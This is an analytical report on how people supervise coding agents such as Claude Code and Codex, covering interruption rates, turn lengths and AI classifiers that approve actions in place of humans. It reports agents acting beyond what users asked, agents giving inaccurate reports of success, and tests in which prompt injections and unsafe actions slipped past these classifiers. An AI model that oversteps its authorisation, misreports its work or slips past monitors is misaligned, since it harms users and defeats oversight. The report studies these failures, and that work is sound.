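The earlier *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the average longest run of consecutive tool calls rose from 9.8 to 21.2. The two studies' figures can't be joined into one long decline, because in August 2025 staff averaged 4.1 turns in this study but 5.4 interventions in the other. Unless the samples differ a lot, interventions must include something besides typed messages, perhaps approvals. If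 they include approvals, staff who turned off permission prompts would have lowered the intervention count without supervising the agent's direction any less.

Claude rated the tasks as harder in August than in February (3.8 against 3.2 on a five-point scale), so easier work probably doesn't explain the decline in turns. The later study shows better results on the hardest tasks, but doesn't show that interventions declined on those tasks.

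### Who makes the decisions

People can also steer an agent without interrupting it, by deciding what it should do. For the expertise report, Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns.

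Claude took about eight actions per turn when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. A user who never interrupts may therefore be either closely directing short stretches of work or leaving both the plan and its execution to the agent.

People who knew the subject gave Claude more to do per prompt and got better results. Sessions rated intermediate or above ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, while others did so in 5% to 7%. This suggests people can give an agent more to do per prompt and still supervise it well.

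However, Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely the person framed the request and whether the person tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. The report therefore can't show that experts are better at correcting agents, because correcting Claude made a person more likely to be rated an expert.

### What rising and falling rates could mean

Anthropic's data on interruptions by experienced users could mean that they watch the agent more closely, or that they give it harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its chart shows that people interrupt more as tasks get more complex. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would help separate the two explanations, and Anthropic seems to have the data to do it.

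A worse agent would also raise the interruption rate. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reported that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, had analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and concluded that Claude Code had become less effective since about February 2026. Anthropic said it had reduced the model's default effort to medium. Whether or not quality fell in this case, a drop in quality could make users interrupt more from one month to the next without any of them paying closer attention.

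The best evidence that fewer corrections can reflect competence comes from *SWE-Together* (2026), which turned recorded sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user. Agents that performed better needed much less correction. The simulated user doesn't get bored or start trusting the agent, so inattention can't explain the result. But the simulated user can't interrupt during a turn and works best when goals are clear, so it is a poor test of the cases where human attention matters most.

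With real people, it is harder to tell whether the agent is competent or the user is inattentive. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and counted breakdowns that showed up when developers corrected the agent or pushed back. The overall rate fell over time, but violations of developers' constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share. The rate could have fallen because agents improved or because developers noticed less, as Yu and colleagues suspect of people who review many agent-written pull requests. An agent that wrongly reports success makes problems harder to notice, because a user who believes the report sees nothing to correct.

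### When a question is worth asking

A question saves work if the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong, but it takes some of the person's time. If a guess has probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong guess causes *r* minutes of rework, and a question takes *a* minutes of the person's time, asking is worthwhile when *p* × *r* is greater than *a*. The *a* minutes include getting back to whatever the person was doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work.

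Suppose a guess has a one in four chance of causing an hour of rework, an expected loss of 15 minutes. If the person has just typed the request and can answer in a minute, the agent should ask. If they have moved on to fixing a bug, asking and guessing are about equally good, and if they are deep in a security review, the agent should guess or wait. When a wrong guess would delete something irreplaceable, the loss is so large that asking is nearly always right.

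Early questions are also more useful to the agent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) withheld information from agents and supplied it at fixed points in more than 6,000 runs. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs kept some value until about halfway. After that point, clarification of any kind left agents doing worse than if they had never asked. The answers in these runs were always correct, though a busy person might give wrong ones.

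*LHAW* (2026) marks an agent's question as redundant if the agent has already asked something similar, and as unnecessary if the task description already contains the answer. It also flags agents that ask at least three questions for little improvement. Anthropic's count of clarification questions doesn't make these distinctions or show when in the task the agent asked each question.

### How well agents judge when to ask

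An agent's questions are well calibrated if it asks when it would otherwise go wrong and continues when it wouldn't. Daniel Vaughan's *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) summarises a test of how coding models handle ambiguous requests. Most models wrote code too soon, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked roughly one question for every three tasks. Models that wrote better code weren't necessarily better at asking questions, and extra reasoning barely helped models spot ambiguity.

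The surrounding software can change this greatly. An earlier post by Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a setup built on the same model that asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three each time. Its solve rate was 14.6 percentage points higher than that of a version that never asked. It solved 77% of the tasks where it asked nothing and 66% of those where it asked, so it seems to have asked mostly on harder tasks. Another model, Kimi K2.6, asked on 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7 questions, and solved 68.5% of those tasks.

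Agents that don't ask may do more than the user wanted. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article, describes a study in which researchers deleted one sentence, about getting the user's consent, from Claude Code's instructions. The share of runs in which the agent went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. In a separate study of 2,208 deliberately incomplete requests, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs broke at least one of the limits the researchers had set. Warnings about possible consequences did little to stop agents when the target was unclear. Ordinary requests are probably clearer, so the rates in daily use should be lower. Anthropic lists getting agents to pursue what users really want among the harder unsolved problems, and doing so requires agents to know when to ask.

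An agent's question also adds no human oversight if nobody answers it. According to Alders (2026), a version of *Claude Code* released on 1 July 2026 gave users 60 seconds to respond to a question before the agent could continue without them. A count of questions from that version would include some that nobody answered.

### Hedwig: learning when to check in

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to stop. They had surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones.

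Before Hedwig acts, a small statistical model scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but are listed for later inspection, and those below 0.20 wait for approval. Each decision by the developer adjusts the model, and developers can set fixed limits that it can't override. Separately, the language model can ask the developer about matters such as a design choice. Hedwig's summary at the end of a session counts these questions separately from the approval requests, which Anthropic's interventions figure doesn't do.

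Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 file changes, using simulated developers. A judge model decided that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about changes of this kind, asked about two. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig stopped four times and Claude Code never did. The researchers ran each condition once and haven't yet tested Hedwig with users, so the results illustrate the design more than they show that it works.

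The bigger problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals, which developers may give without reading. It treats approvals as evidence that similar actions are acceptable, and infers from an approval rate of 90% or more that the developer wants fewer check-ins. But Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. If a tired developer approved prompts without reading them, such a system would learn to ask less often. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which could help if it discounted hasty approvals.

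### Data that would separate the explanations

Better labels are part of the solution. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections, interruptions and changes of direction. It doesn't count user input as an objection if it answers the agent's question or adds information the agent couldn't have had. Applied to Anthropic's data, these labels would separate corrections from missing context, which are now grouped in one category that makes up 32% of interruptions.

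Labels still can't show what people failed to notice. To find that out, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made, including those found later, and how closely people were watching. The table lists what else we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Interruptions | Explanation | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Closer watching | People stop the agent sooner after a mistake and catch a larger share of mistakes |
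| Rise | Harder tasks | The rate stays flat among tasks of similar difficulty |
| Rise | Worse agent | The same users correct it more on similar tasks, often after an update |
| Fall | Competence | The agent makes fewer mistakes, including those found later |
| Fall | Justified trust | People watch less, and the number of uncaught mistakes stays low |
| Fall | Inattention | People catch a smaller share of mistakes, and more surface later |

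The share of mistakes caught is the hardest of these to measure, but a version of Anthropic's planted-command experiment would work. A harness could occasionally display a harmless but clearly off-task step, such as an edit to an unrelated file, and record whether and how quickly the user interrupted. Unlike a permission prompt, the step wouldn't require a response, so the test would show whether the user was watching.

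## How long agents run alone, and how many one person supervises

The usual measure of how long an agent runs alone is turn duration, the time from when the agent starts until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted. This can overstate the time it runs unattended, because a turn can include permission prompts. During a 20-minute turn, a developer might approve a command every minute or be away at lunch. Anthropic doesn't list permission prompts among the things that end a turn, so the time Claude Code spends waiting for approval may also count as running time.

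### Why the longest turns matter most

Turns vary so much in length that an average describes few of them. Suppose a team runs 1,000 turns, of which 990 last 45 seconds and ten last 45 minutes. The median is 45 seconds and the mean is about 72 seconds, but the ten long turns make up 38% of the agents' working time. If those ten turns double to 90 minutes, their share rises to 55% and the median stays the same. The long turns are probably also the least supervised, since few people watch a screen for 45 minutes.

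Analysts report high percentiles of turn length as well as the median. The 99.9th percentile is the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. A developer who starts 50 turns a day would have a turn longer than that about once every 20 working days.

Real sessions are similarly lopsided. In *SWE-chat*, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half. Yet the mean turn was 6.3 minutes when users asked the agent to write or change code, and 3.5 minutes when they asked it to explain or test code. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the means include slower agents than Claude Code or a few turns lasted many hours, perhaps because somebody left an agent open overnight.

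### Claude Code's longest turns

Anthropic reported in a February 2026 study that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months, and nearly all percentiles below the 99th were about as stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

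Anthropic says that the rise was smooth, and that better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It suggests that heavy users were trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. But the chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which softens jumps, and users don't all switch models on the same day. Latent Space's newsletter commentary, *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, also describes a rebound after the decline, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. If that is right, at least one change coincided with a model release.

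Anthropic offers two hypotheses for the decline. People returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work, and the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower a high percentile even if nobody changes their habits. For example, if users run 100,000 turns a day, the 99.9th percentile is the 100th longest turn, which might last 45 minutes. If newcomers add another 100,000 short turns, it becomes the 200th longest, which might last 38 minutes.

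### Later measurements in 2026

In the spring, Jellyfish Research reported longer runs from its Claude Code telemetry, with a median of one minute, a 95th percentile of eight minutes, a 99th of 27 and a 99.9th of 94. Its formula counts in minutes and adds one to the difference between start and end, so the lowest possible value is one minute and the median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. Jellyfish also counts idle time and has different customers, so the 94 minutes isn't evidence that the longest runs had doubled since January. In a small sample of its longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test to finish, and another had been checking something every ten minutes without producing output.

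Jellyfish Research also found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose above 150 minutes when users first adopted Opus 4.7, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of Opus 4.6. It thinks users were exploring what the new model could do. But a 99.9th percentile calculated from 5,000 turns depends on the five longest, so the figures for a new model's first days may be mostly noise.

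In 83% of the longest turns in this data, people were actively involved for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of those in the shortest group. Much of this gap arises because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one. The telemetry also can't show whether the person was watching without typing.

In *SWE-chat*, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's turn length was 55 minutes over January to September 2026. It fluctuated during that period, while the median was stable. Turns in *SWE-chat* end only when the agent gives its response, whereas in Anthropic's data a question to the user also ends a turn. The *SWE-chat* figure may therefore include the time people took to answer questions.

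Vorwerck's claim that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode may not be about the length of turns. She doesn't define an interruption, but she attributes the gain to sessions pausing less often, which suggests that permission prompts count as interruptions. If an 18-minute turn has eight evenly spaced prompts, the agent works for two minutes at a time. Without the prompts it works for 18 minutes at a time, nine times as long, although the length of the turn and the work done are the same.

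OpenAI has published a different measure, the total time that a person's agents run in a day. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the running time of all the turns each Codex user started in a day, both inside and outside the company. They left out batch scripts and any gap of more than 30 minutes, which usually meant that Codex was waiting for the user. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of turns. At the 99th percentile, the recent daily total was about 71 hours, which is possible because the researchers count overlapping turns separately. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *How agents are transforming work*, gives "more than 60 hours" for the same group. These totals don't show how long an agent ran without stopping, since 2.5 hours could be one long run or 200 runs of 45 seconds.

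| Source | What it counts | Typical value | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to February | Start of work until the agent finishes, asks or is stopped | Median 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research, spring | Whole minutes between user activity, idle time included | Median 1 minute, the minimum | 99.9th percentile: 94 minutes |
| *SWE-chat*, to September | User's prompt to agent's response | Median 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |
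| Johnston and colleagues, June | All of one OpenAI employee's turns in a day, without gaps over 30 minutes | Median 2.5 hours | 99th percentile: about 71 hours |
| Vorwerck, August | Time between undefined interruptions | Nine times the old default | Not given |

Single runs can be far longer than any of these percentiles. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving him three pull requests to review. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes giving Codex an empty project, full access and instructions to build a design tool. Codex ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The developer calls this an experiment. Neither story shows how often people let agents run that long.

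### Model speed and subagents

A faster model shortens runs without changing how much people delegate. Anthropic says its Fast Mode generates text 2.5 times as fast as regular Opus 4.6. If an agent spends 30 minutes generating text and 15 minutes waiting for tests, Fast Mode cuts the turn from 45 minutes to 27. The agent takes the same actions, but the person has less time to notice a mistake.

Models can also differ in how long they take to do similar work. *AgentTime* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which two agents were asked to re-implement the same programs. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 ran for a mean of 85 minutes and passed 65.1% of the tests, while Codex with GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. A company that switched from the first agent to the second could see its run lengths fall by about 80% without any change in how its staff supervised.

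Subagents complicate turn length as a measure because they can work at the same time. If an agent starts three subagents that each need ten minutes, the turn grows by about ten minutes if they run simultaneously and 30 if they run one after another. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that Codex delegates early and often, but that many of its runs never have several subagents working at once. An update that made subagents overlap more would therefore shorten turns but increase the number of unwatched actions per minute.

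### Run length and METR's time horizon

Readers often compare these run lengths with the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends on them.

METR's trend measures tasks by how long they take people, so it doesn't predict how long an agent will run. If a task takes a person four hours, an agent could finish it in ten minutes, and it could run all night on a task that takes a person a morning. Jellyfish Research nonetheless projects from the trend that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to "run for as long as 4 hours on a single task".

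Anthropic suggests there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. It compares METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate to the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two measures aren't directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them, but in the main text it still concludes that together they suggest an overhang.

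The size of the gap depends on how fast the agent works. An agent seven times as fast as a person would do nearly five hours of human work in 42 minutes, which would leave no gap at the 99.9th percentile. That speed is a guess, but a plausible one, since *AgentTime* notes that agents often finish in minutes what could take people hours or days.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar for leaving an agent alone, especially where failure would be serious. METR's tests have no real consequences and give the agent nobody to consult, while a sensible user may want to check the work halfway through. Many turns are short because the request was small. The most common specific request in *SWE-chat* was to understand existing code, and explaining code would not take an hour however much the user trusted the agent.

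Anthropic's better evidence for the overhang is that the longest turns grew smoothly and that, in its own staff's sessions, success on the hardest tasks doubled as interventions fell. Both findings are consistent with users having previously given the models less autonomy than they could handle, but improving models would also produce the second.

A fairer comparison would use human time for both measures. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request that a small sample of individual users sent to Codex. The share of users who had made at least one request estimated to need eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. About a quarter had therefore requested a longer task than METR estimated Opus 4.5 could complete half the time. The estimates don't measure whether Codex completed the requests.

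According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful tasks at the company that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so there could still be an overhang. But the finding suggests that removing the person would lower the success rate on tasks of that size, even though METR's figure for an agent working alone might seem to put them within reach. Capability is also getting harder to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

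### How many agents people run at once

A person who doesn't have to watch an agent can start another. Johnston and colleagues measured the most Codex turns each user had running at once in the week before 11 June 2026, counting only separate conversations that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. The peak was one for 67.4% of users on business plans and 63.9% of users on personal plans, and two for most of the others. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% peaked at one, and 28.6% reached five or more.

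These are weekly peaks, so someone who once sent five quick requests within a minute counts the same as someone who supervises five agents all day. OpenAI's staff are also unusual in having no usage limits on the tools and many colleagues to learn from.

OpenAI later reported that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The count of four or more includes subagents, so a researcher who sends one request to an agent that starts three subagents counts as running four agents, although there is only one conversation to supervise. A change in how the software delegates can therefore raise the number of researchers who reach four, while the count by Johnston and colleagues rises only when people have more conversations going.

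### Fan-out

In 2003, long before coding agents existed, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich gave a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

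Each robot alternates between working alone and receiving attention. While one works alone, the person can attend to others, and the number that fit in that time is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. The "+ 1" is the robot receiving attention.

The formula works for coding agents if neglect time is the length of a run and interaction time is the time spent reading the result and writing the next request. An agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention has a fan-out of 45 ÷ 5 + 1 = 10. One that runs for 45 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 45 ÷ 15 + 1 = 4. Supervising that many agents keeps the person busy without a break in both cases, but they handle 12 results an hour with the long runs and 240 with the short ones.

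The long runs get 6.7 minutes of human attention per hour of agent work, and the short ones get 20. At 6.7 minutes per hour, the 71 hours of daily agent work at the top of OpenAI's distribution would need nearly eight hours of attention, a full working day. At 20, they would need almost 24 hours. The heaviest users must therefore be relying on long runs, giving each run less attention, or both. The median employee, with 2.5 hours of agent work, could in principle watch all of it.

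Fan-out is an upper limit, and real supervisors will fall short of it for several reasons, one of which is that finished agents have to wait for attention. The figure of ten assumes that agents finish one after another, exactly five minutes apart. If run and attention times vary randomly around the same averages, several agents will sometimes finish together and at other times none will. In a standard queueing model where both times are exponentially distributed, a finished agent waits an average of about ten minutes. About 7.5 of the ten agents are then working on average, compared with nine under perfect timing.

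Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to remember what the agent was supposed to do and why before judging its result. If this adds ten minutes to the five, the fan-out for 45-minute runs drops from ten to four. For 45-second runs, one extra minute reduces it from four to 1.6, so a second agent is hardly worth running. This may partly explain why most people outside OpenAI run one agent at a time, though many may not have enough work to delegate.

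Lost awareness affects both numbers in the formula. A robot's neglect time ends when its performance becomes unacceptable, but a coding agent may keep working past that point. If it misunderstands the task after ten minutes and works for another 35, its neglect time is only ten minutes and the fan-out is three. A supervisor with nine other agents won't find out until the run ends. Interaction time probably grows with the length of the run, because there is more work to check. If every nine minutes of running adds one minute of review, the fan-out stays at ten however long the agents run.

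People can also make the interaction time as short as they like. Someone who gives each 45-minute run one minute of attention instead of five raises the fan-out from 10 to 46 without the agents improving. The Nuro engineer who described opening three or four sessions and checking in when he needs to may have agents that need little attention, or he may be giving them too little. The concurrency figures from Johnston and colleagues don't show which is true in such cases, because they don't include the time people spend on each agent.

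## Machine reviewers that replace human approval

One person can keep ten agents busy only if the agents rarely stop to ask permission. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both made this easier by having a second AI model decide whether to approve an action, in place of a person. Replacing the human approver also affects which actions get checked at all.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, does not check file reads, edits to ordinary project files or commands that match a narrow rule. Anthropic exempts the edits because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests, subagent launches and changes outside the project. An optional setting suspends the narrow rules, so the classifier checks almost every shell command and the user waits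 a little longer for each one.

The classifier is a Claude model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the second rarely runs.

In the original design, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Removing the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and removing tool output keeps out hidden instructions from an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. A version given only the tool calls caught the most, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for. But without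 tool output, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic has since added some context, such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

The classifier checks each call against more than 20 default rules about matters such as destroying data, weakening security and skipping review. A user's request can override most of them, but only if it specifically describes the action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

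When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. When no person is available, as in a scripted run, Anthropic designed Claude Code to end the process instead. These limits work best against an agent that keeps attempting the same kind of blocked action. If the blocks are scattered, the classifier could stop 19 actions in a session before a person has to review anything.

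### Auto-review in Codex

Auto-review handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, these include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the allowed folders and visits to new websites. An agent can normally delete the wrong project file without review, because the sandbox allows the deletion.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It sees more than Anthropic's classifier did in the original design, including tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. The extra information gives it a better chance of understanding an unusual request, but also exposes it to text that the agent or an outsider wrote.

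When the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a safer alternative or stop and ask. Trębacz and colleagues report that inside OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

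### The companies' own tests

Anthropic tested the March version of auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Its fast first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second check cleared about 95% of the calls the first one flagged.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It missed 17%, or about nine. The fast check alone missed 6.6%, so in roughly 60% of the misses, the fast check had flagged the action and the second check let it through. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

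Those 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may also find hard to notice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic had found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

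Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when dangerous calls are rare. If 10 of 10,000 reviewed calls are dangerous, the classifier blocks about eight of them and, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 40 harmless calls, so five in six blocks are mistakes. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at the same false-positive rate, a session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so Gusto's figure could be the same even if its agents had never tried anything dangerous.

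OpenAI tested the safety of Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases, because the company's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review cut stops for human approval by a factor of about 200 and caught 90.3% of the cases of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. For prompt injection, it caught 99.3% of cases in three attack categories, but 90.2% once the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say it let those cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough to block.

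Auto-review's 90.3% isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 83%, because one test used synthetic cases and the other real ones. The 90.3% also applies only to actions that reach the reviewer. If 60% of dangerous actions cross the sandbox boundary, Auto-review stops about 54% of all dangerous actions, and the sandbox has to limit the damage from the rest. Trębacz and colleagues don't report the actual share that crosses.

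### Tests by outsiders

Four outside groups have tested these reviewers, two of them working with Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and then tested again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so the rate for new ones may be higher.

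Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that difference may come from the sandbox, which Full Access removes. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the tests, which could change the result.

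*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results for auto mode. The study gave Claude Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster, and the requests often left the exact scope unclear. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier did not review. The classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed.

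The classifier reviewed 64% of the unsafe actions and caught 30% of those, so auto mode stopped 19% overall. Ji and colleagues emphasize that this was a stress test, with permitted and forbidden targets placed side by side, and that the result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. The simulated systems also kept their operational records in project files, which made unreviewed edits more dangerous than they would be in ordinary programming. Another model graded the actions, though a human agreed with it on 44 of 50.

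Wu and colleagues, in *Shall We Approve?*, compared auto mode with running an agent without any approval. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, harm occurred in 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% without approval. On their own benchmark, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 62.7% and 71.6%. The agent also completed fewer of the 682 tasks safely under auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4% without approval. The researchers used an agent from a company other than Anthropic, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, and ran the no-approval agent in a different harness. The comparison is therefore a rough test of auto mode's design and gives little evidence about the product Anthropic sells. They left out Auto-review because most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, where it wouldn't review them.

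| Test | Reviewer | Share of dangerous actions or attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions | Auto mode, March | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | Auto mode | 11% |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | Auto mode, after changes | 7% |
| Trajectory Labs, prompt injection | Auto mode | 0% |
| Trajectory Labs, prompt injection | Auto-review, July | 5.83% |
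| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review, April | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous maintenance tasks | Auto mode, April | 81.0% |

Catch rates for machine reviewers differ more between tests than between any two products, so a single rate is meaningful only when reported with the kind of danger it covers.

### Harm in flagged sessions

The best evidence on whether auto mode prevents harm in real work, which benchmarks can't show, is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. In that comparison, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The grading model scored severity from 0, for a fully reversible local change, to 10, and "serious" means at least 7. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity, but gives no session counts.

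These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how the flagging works. For example, if people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems might flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with such harm. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had a larger number of harmful sessions. This could happen if a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged, but Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag. Session length could bias the result in the other direction, because auto mode sessions probably contain more actions and so more chances for something to go wrong.

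Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may have been more experienced or doing less delicate work. The restriction to accounts that let Anthropic use their data may also leave out many companies with sensitive systems.

The classifier decides whether the user authorised an action, and the grading model later answers nearly the same question. If both tend to read vague requests as consent, the grader will treat some of the classifier's misses as requested actions, and they won't count as unrequested harm. Manual sessions don't get this advantage, because a person's mistakes are unlikely to match the grader's. Anthropic doesn't say which model did the grading or whether people checked a sample of the grades.

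The gap is smaller than expected from the planted-command experiment. In that experiment, people let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, about an eighth as many. The same ratio would reduce the 6.3% figure for flagged sessions to about 0.8%, but the observed figure is 2.4%. Real harm may be harder for the classifier to recognise than the planted commands, and some of it probably came from actions that skipped the classifier.

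### Whether machine review counts as oversight

The case for counting machine review is that approval exists to stop dangerous actions before they run, and the classifier stopped them much more often than the 1,053 testers did. If the oversight ratio counts only human reviews, it is zero in both auto mode and bypass mode, though only auto mode has a reviewer. By that measure, someone who switches from Manual mode to auto mode appears to give up all oversight, even if auto mode blocks more dangerous actions.

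The agent and its reviewer may share blind spots. By default, Claude Code's classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, and the agent is another Claude model or also Sonnet 5. According to Anthropic, if Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code usually uses the session's own model as the classifier, so the model reviews its own actions. OpenAI's code reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code that Codex had written than in other code.

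Using a model from another company may not solve this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models from several companies each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reviewers shown a wrong and a correct version of the same change told the two apart in only 4% to 19% of pairs. These results don't transfer directly to approving commands, because judging whether code does what somebody wanted is different from judging whether a command is dangerous. But they suggest that a second model is a weak check when the agent has misunderstood the request.

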